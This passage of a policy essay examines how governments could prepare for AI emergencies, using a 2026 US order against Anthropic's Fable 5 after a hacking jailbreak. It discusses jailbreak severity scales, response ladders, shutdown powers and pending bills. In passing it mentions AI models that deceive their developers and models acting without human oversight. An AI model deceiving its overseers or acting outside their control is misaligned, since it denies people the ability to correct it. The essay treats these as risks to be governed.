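Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, argues that rules can help rather than hinder in an emergency. His *In Case of Emergency* (2009) points to hospital emergency rooms, where staff follow set protocols because they have no time to think everything through and a forgotten step can kill a patient. Legal procedures can similarly keep officials from acting on a false report that nobody checked. Bruce Ackerman of Yale accepts that the executive should act first but wants emergency powers to be hard to keep. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that they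 lapse after a short time unless legislators renew them, with the required majority rising at each renewal until it reaches 80 percent.

Recent cases give Posner and Vermeule a good deal of support. During the Gulf spill, a judge blocked the Interior Department's pause on deep-water drilling as too broad, but the department soon replaced it with another that, according to Carrigan, had a very similar effect. Members of Congress sent questions about Fable 5, and the only lawsuit over it ended without a ruling. The drone case went the other way, but it concerned a $5 registration fee rather than a crisis.

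Their faith in politics is less convincing. Voters and allies can restrain a president only if they know what the government has done. They knew about the order against Fable 5, but they may never hear of a model that officials quietly persuaded a company to hold back. Relying on political restraint therefore requires some of the openness that lawyers ask for.

The disagreement also matters less for the table than it seems, because Commerce could have given written reasons and set an expiry date and still acted that Friday. Consulting other agencies takes longer, but half a dozen senior officials were already on the phone with Anthropic.

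### Other explanations

Institutions may deserve less credit and blame than the table suggests. The responses that went well mostly dealt with dangers that were moderate or already past. On the day of the flash crash, share prices recovered within the hour, and the SEC then had five weeks to approve a trading pause. In September 2008, it had to act while banks were failing. The agency had the same legal tradition and much the same kind of staff both times, yet it produced one of the best responses in the table and one of the worst, so its institutional features cannot explain most of the difference. The time available and how well the remedy fitted the problem probably explain more.

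Companies' willingness to cooperate also matters. OpenAI negotiated its return to Italy, while DeepSeek remained banned under the same privacy law. American officials also blamed the Fable order on a lack of cooperation, and one told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic disputes their account, and an agency that has acted harshly has an obvious reason to blame the company.

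Cooperation also depends partly on the institution. OpenAI had a large European business to protect and faced a regulator with real powers. Developers gave the British institute more access once its staff could tell them something useful about their models. In both cases a well-equipped institution got more help, so treating cooperation as a separate cause would understate what the institution achieved.

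The number of suppliers may matter more than either. Researchers in 1974 had few other places to do their work, and dealers in 2005 could not easily trade around one another, but users of AI often have alternatives. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the end of the Fable order partly to the continued availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere. The administration took the opposite view. If the article is right, a better-designed order would have been fairer to Anthropic but would not have protected anyone for much longer.

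### How far ten cases can go

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. Even if each feature were either present or absent, the table could contain at most ten of the 64 possible combinations. Several features also tend to occur together. An agency with expert staff is more likely to collect data and write down its reasons, so nobody can tell from these cases which of the three improved the response.

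The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample, because an agency that notices a new danger early and deals with it through a few telephone calls may leave no controversy to write about. *Recalibrating risk* (2017), the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, acknowledges a similar problem. The book studied crises that were typically followed by regulatory change, so its cases can show how rules change after a crisis but not how often they do. The chapter mentions Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as events that arguably produced no significant change in regulation.

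A larger literature has not solved these problems. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 428 articles from 20 years of research and found that scholars use the word "crisis" inconsistently and often explain each case afterward by its particular circumstances, without a theory they could test on the next one. The table has the same weakness, because one person rated both the features and the outcomes, already knowing how each case ended.

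Two of the three good responses were also in finance, where results are easy to count. Good data may have helped the regulators, but it also made their success visible. An equally good response to a privacy risk might look only "mixed" because no such data exists.

Hindsight also distorts judgement through what economists call policy regret, the subject of a separate chapter in the book, *Economic Analysis, Risk Regulation, and the Dynamics of Policy Regret* (2017). Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost €1 billion, and preventing it would cost €50 million. The expected loss is €10 million, so they are right not to pay. If the accident happens, everyone will regret the decision and demand the precaution to prevent a repeat, but the accident should change the policy only as far as it changes the estimate of the risk. If investigators conclude that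 the true chance was 3 percent, the expected loss is still only €30 million, and the precaution is still too expensive.

Responses that seem to have been unnecessary should be judged with the same care. Most recombinant DNA work proved safe, but that does not make the 1974 pause a mistake, because its organisers could not have known. No one outside the government can say with confidence what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online in June. If evidence emerges that attackers were already using the jailbreak to do serious damage, the order will deserve a better rating for harm averted, but the lack of written reasons and an end date would still count against it.

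## What AI oversight can prepare before the next surprise

In June 2026, officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, no procedure for deciding what to do about it and no date for reviewing the decision. Governments cannot write rules for capabilities that nobody has foreseen, but they can settle these three things in advance, whether the next surprise involves hacking, biology or something else.

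John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the handling of Fable 5 "vibe policymaking". In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he says the government should establish who decides, on what evidence, and what notice and recourse the company gets.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help hackers. A reviewer scores four factors to place each finding on a scale from CJS-0 (no concern) to CJS-4 (critical), where each level is several times as serious as the one below.

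| What the reviewer scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers get nothing that existing tools don't give them | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes a lot of skill to turn into an attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

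Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the result is a minimum that reviewers can raise, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

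Measuring gain this way keeps officials from overreacting to capabilities that aren't new, but it misses gradual increases in danger. If all public models slowly get better at hacking, each new jailbreak scores low because it adds little to what attackers can already do, even as attackers become much more dangerous. Officials would still need to test models' absolute capabilities, as Britain's AISI does with simulated networks.

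A person familiar with the June dispute told Axios that a shared scale might have prevented the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). That seems plausible only if officials would have trusted the score. They did not trust Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, so someone other than the developer would have to assign it.

The scale also covers only hacking. Anthropic launched a programme for outsiders to report hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme as unusually open. But the article favours similar channels for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and notes that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

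A broader proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have US agencies rate both models and the holes in their safeguards. Its hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would come with required protections. The idea comes from the categories the government already uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Rating the model itself would help with one like Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to break.

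### From a score to an action

Officials still have to decide how to act on a score, so Bailey proposes a response ladder, a list agreed in advance that matches each level of danger to an official action. Bailey does not specify the steps, so the ones below are only an illustration.

| Severity | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the finding and do nothing more | Government testing office |
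| CJS-1 | Developer fixes it in a routine update | Developer |
| CJS-2 | Developer fixes it within a week and officials retest | Government testing office |
| CJS-3 | Developer blocks the affected functions for unvetted users within a day | Commerce Secretary |
| CJS-4 | Developer suspends public access for up to three days | Commerce Secretary, then a judge for any extension |

The events of 12 June are a fair test of this ladder because officials had less than a day to act. The next table assumes that Amazon's report reached CAISI, the testing office, on Thursday evening.

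| Deadline | Who would decide what | Evidence | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9 p.m. | CAISI opens a case and sends the report to Anthropic | Amazon's prompts and the model's answers | Amazon told officials that evening |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | CAISI gives a provisional score | Its attempt to repeat the jailbreak, and the same requests put to rival models | The matter reached the White House chief of staff |
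| Friday, 1 p.m. | The Commerce Secretary tells Anthropic in writing which response applies | The score and the reasons for it | Officials demanded a shutdown by telephone and gave no details, according to a source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | Anthropic contests the score or offers a fix | Anthropic's own tests | Calls continued |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | The Secretary issues, narrows or drops the order | Both sides' evidence | The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. |
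| Monday, 5 p.m. | A judge extends the order, or it lapses | The full test results | The order lasted 18 days |

If CAISI had found that other public models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, as Anthropic maintained, the capability gain would have been zero and the case would have closed on Friday morning. If the jailbreak had instead unlocked Mythos's full abilities, as officials said, it would have scored high on gain and breadth. Its discoverability score would have depended on whether Amazon alone knew the technique. Officials who suspected that a group linked to China had used it would have had to show the reviewers why, in a classified setting if necessary. At CJS-4 the public would have lost Fable for the weekend, but Mythos's vetted users and Anthropic's foreign staff would have kept working.

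CAISI might well have had no firm answer by 9 a.m. The ladder needs a default for that case, and a reasonable one is to act on the higher plausible score, only until Monday. A three-day suspension costs roughly a sixth as much as an 18-day one, and officials can end it once the tests are complete.

The timetable is no slower than the real one, but it requires more preparation. A small office like CAISI would need staff on call at night, computers ready to use and a current record of what rival models can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year, more than five times its budget, to do the work the president's AI action plan assigns it, according to Axios. Even if the office were well funded, only a law could make the Secretary wait for its score.

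### A legal power to halt a model

If a law explicitly let officials halt a dangerous model, they would not have to argue about whether a prompt counts as an export. The law could also require them to give notice, write down their reasons and go before a judge quickly.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that set a high bar for ordering a halt to an AI model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said this let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

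Anthropic's figures are almost the same as those California's SB 53 already uses to define a catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" matters more, because officials who have just discovered a new capability can rarely show that someone is about to misuse it. On the public evidence, the June jailbreak would not have met this test, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result.

A law could set a higher bar for long orders than for short ones. Federal courts already do something like this with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side but which normally expire within 14 days. For example, the Commerce Secretary could act alone for three days on credible evidence of serious danger. To extend the order, the Secretary would have to persuade a judge that the danger was likely and that no narrower measure would be enough.

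Chatham House, a London think tank, proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically when events meet conditions the government has set in advance. These powers would be subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic triggers make it harder to single out one company, but they can misfire, as the first trading pauses did after mistaken trades. Someone should at least confirm that the danger is real before a halt lasts more than a few hours.

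The most serious objection is that officials would use the power against companies they dislike. The Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic raised that suspicion about the June order. Involving a judge and requiring written reasons would help, but officials can write respectable reasons for a decision they made out of spite. A more direct protection would be to require CAISI to run the same tests on rival models and publish the comparison, with any dangerous details removed. If a rival model had the same capabilities, officials would have to restrict both models or explain why they had not.

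Even without a new law, officials can use export controls or quiet requests, which have fewer protections. If Congress adds a halting power but leaves those tools unchanged, it could still make matters worse. A law meant to prevent abuse should also say when Commerce may no longer use an export-control letter for the same purpose.

### The bills in Congress

Three main bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found a similar structure in all three. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

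| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

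The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. The emergency power would cover models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

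The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not face the main requirements until December 2028. AISI's expert-level hacking challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in less than 18 months. The Secretary would also hold an emergency power before the evaluators and standards that should inform its use were in place. Congress could reduce this problem by funding CAISI immediately and requiring the Secretary to consult it before each order.

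Who does the testing also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Because only about five companies are at the frontier, the paper suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private assessors would be easier to expand if more companies reached the frontier, but they would compete for business from the companies they judge unless someone else assigned and paid them.

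Congress has also moved away from overriding state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

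### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have the main American laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Its penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit.

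AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also by Bailey, recommends starting with required transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company that publishes its plan still writes its own standards, and SB 53 gives California no power to halt a model.

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that California set minimum standards for AI and require independent testing during training, development and use. Under the recommendations, described in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

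The proposals came out of an order Newsom signed in September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and the new plan would also let the state order a shutdown. The legislature would have to act on the plan under a new governor. Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

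A shutdown order from California could have effects worldwide, since many leading developers are based there. If the order conflicted with a federal decision to keep a model running for defenders, the developer would not know which to follow. California and the Commerce Department could at least agree in advance to share test results and warn each other before acting.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. That is a fair criticism of the published summaries. But a statute should probably keep the general wording, because a precise list would leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Regulators could explain the wording in a published severity scale and update the scale each year.

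### Thresholds that trigger duties

Officials can also attach duties to a capability before any model has it. This lets people agree on what to do if a danger arrives, even if they disagree about when it will. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights against theft by professional spies if the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Such promises are called if-then commitments, and a company's collection of them is called a frontier safety policy.

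The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models uses the same approach. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), developers that sign must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it, which gives regulators some time to prepare. The code also makes "serious incident" reporting more precise by setting a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

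A capability threshold needs a test with enough attempts to measure a model's success rate reliably. Suppose a duty applies to any model that completes a simulated attack at least half the time, and officials give each model ten attempts, as AISI did. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would still reach the threshold about 37 percent of the time by chance, and a model with a rate of 60 percent would miss it about 17 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the first model would reach the threshold only about 3 percent of the time. More attempts use more computing, but this costs far less than a mistaken shutdown.

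Companies may also loosen their own safety thresholds as they approach them. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate because, it said, one company cannot solve the problem alone. The policy director of METR worried that giving up clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without setting off an alarm. A legal threshold would bind rivals too, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise.

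It would not address dangers that nobody listed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but does not clearly cover one in which a criminal directs the model through each step. The users who made Grok undress women in photographs did serious harm without approaching any threshold for catastrophe.

Regulators can partly prepare for the next surprise by requiring developers to report surprises as well as disasters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft that became the FRONTIER Act did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. According to Bureau of AI, that draft left out models that deceive their developers, but the revised bill would cover them. Developers could also be required to tell CAISI whenever a model does much better on a test than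 they predicted, whatever the subject.

### China's four phases

Zhang and colleagues propose fitting frontier safety policies into China's existing general emergency system. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases, which officials have used for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, China added AI security to the risks that authorities should monitor under its national emergency plan.

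| Phase | What the proposal would add for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety measures tied to capability thresholds, and channels for companies to warn officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities, and checks for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Quick fixes, restricted access to the model and reports to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for causes instead of culprits, updated policies and exercises |

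In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued final guidelines that sort generative-AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Chinese rules mostly concern forbidden content and ordinary security, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer keep a safety policy.

This plan would spare China from having to invent a command structure for AI, because many officials already know their jobs in an emergency. It is weaker on the third phase than on the first two, because it mainly describes what developers and data-centre operators could do once a crisis begins and does not settle which official could overrule them.

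The record on disclosure is also poor. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none has done so. A survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk tests. Zhang and colleagues note that several Western signatories broke the same promise made in Seoul. A legal duty to disclose would help, but if companies reported only to the state, foreign governments would learn little about a danger that could spread to their countries.

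### Agreements and rehearsals

Governments could draft agreements with one another now and sign them when a crisis makes signing possible. Chatham House points to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so negotiators already had a text to work from once there was political support.

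Chatham House thinks such a draft needs a fixed core of settled obligations and wording, plus separate parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis. The draft should also rely on existing institutions. For AI, the international network of safety institutes could supply experts for rapid-response teams, and senior officials could set up direct lines like the one between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

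Rival powers may never sign, and a draft is useless without political will, but allies could begin with a short, modest protocol. To soften the effect of another order like the one in June, it could require a government to warn its allies a few hours before it halts a model, share the severity score and allow a temporary exemption for essential services.

Officials and companies should also rehearse their emergency response. Exercises mainly test whether participants can reach one another, agree on a score and carry out an order, so they do not have to predict the next capability. New York's emergency managers benefited in 2001 from having practised for a different disaster. If Commerce and Anthropic had rehearsed an order to block foreign users, they would probably have discovered beforehand that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. They could then have built a list of verified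 customers or written a different kind of order.

Bureau of AI advises organisations to record who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else stops working. It also suggests live drills where possible. For example, a developer could switch off a model for a small group of volunteers, or a hospital could work for an afternoon without its AI supplier. These drills cause some disruption, but far less than learning the same lessons from a real shutdown.

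### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI think governments should put preparation ahead of most restrictions. *Radical Optionality*, their paper, proposes building the regulator first as a way around the Collingridge dilemma, because a government that waits for certainty may not have time to build one. The regulator would have expert staff, access to information about frontier models, protected channels for whistleblowers, secure ways to share findings with allies, and definitions it can update without a new statute.

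Flexible definitions are a good answer to the worry that early rules will lock in mistakes. A regulator with such definitions could have exempted trivial risks from America's 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives without waiting for Congress. Congress can give an agency that flexibility even after *Loper Bright*, as long as the statute clearly hands over the decision.

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place a negligible burden on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That may be too optimistic, because mandatory testing and reporting take engineers' time and can delay a launch. The measures are still cheap insurance, since raising CAISI's budget to $84 million would take about $69 million more a year, which is small compared with the losses from one badly judged shutdown of a widely used model.

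The approach offers less to anyone who thinks the danger has already arrived, since capacity protects nobody until a government uses it. A government still has to decide when to start restricting models, and it may keep putting that off while saying it is preparing. Bullock seems open to firmer measures now. In November he praised California's recommendations, including the proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America.

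### Making society harder to hurt

The measures described so far are meant to control models or the companies that make them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on new capabilities.

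Resilience is especially useful when officials cannot foresee the danger. Tested backups and up-to-date software help protect a hospital whether the attack comes from an American model, a Chinese model, an open model that nobody can recall or a human hacker. Officials don't have to identify the attacker's model first. A response ladder, by contrast, works only on companies that will obey, and only after someone has noticed the problem.

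Some dangers are much harder to defend against than others. Software companies can release a patch within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. Resilience also depends on thousands of organisations, many of them short of money, while halting a model may require only one developer to act. Governments would be unwise to give up control of models in the hope that defences will improve, especially for the worst biological risks.

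The two approaches also make each other cheaper. In the earlier invented example, hospitals needed ten days to repair their systems, and a pause cost €1 million a day. If better preparation had cut the repairs to three days, a pause of that length would give the same protection for €3 million instead of €10 million. The pause would then be worth ordering if the chance of danger was above 0.75 percent, rather than 2.5 percent. A hospital or business that can switch to a second AI supplier would also lose less if officials halted the wrong model.
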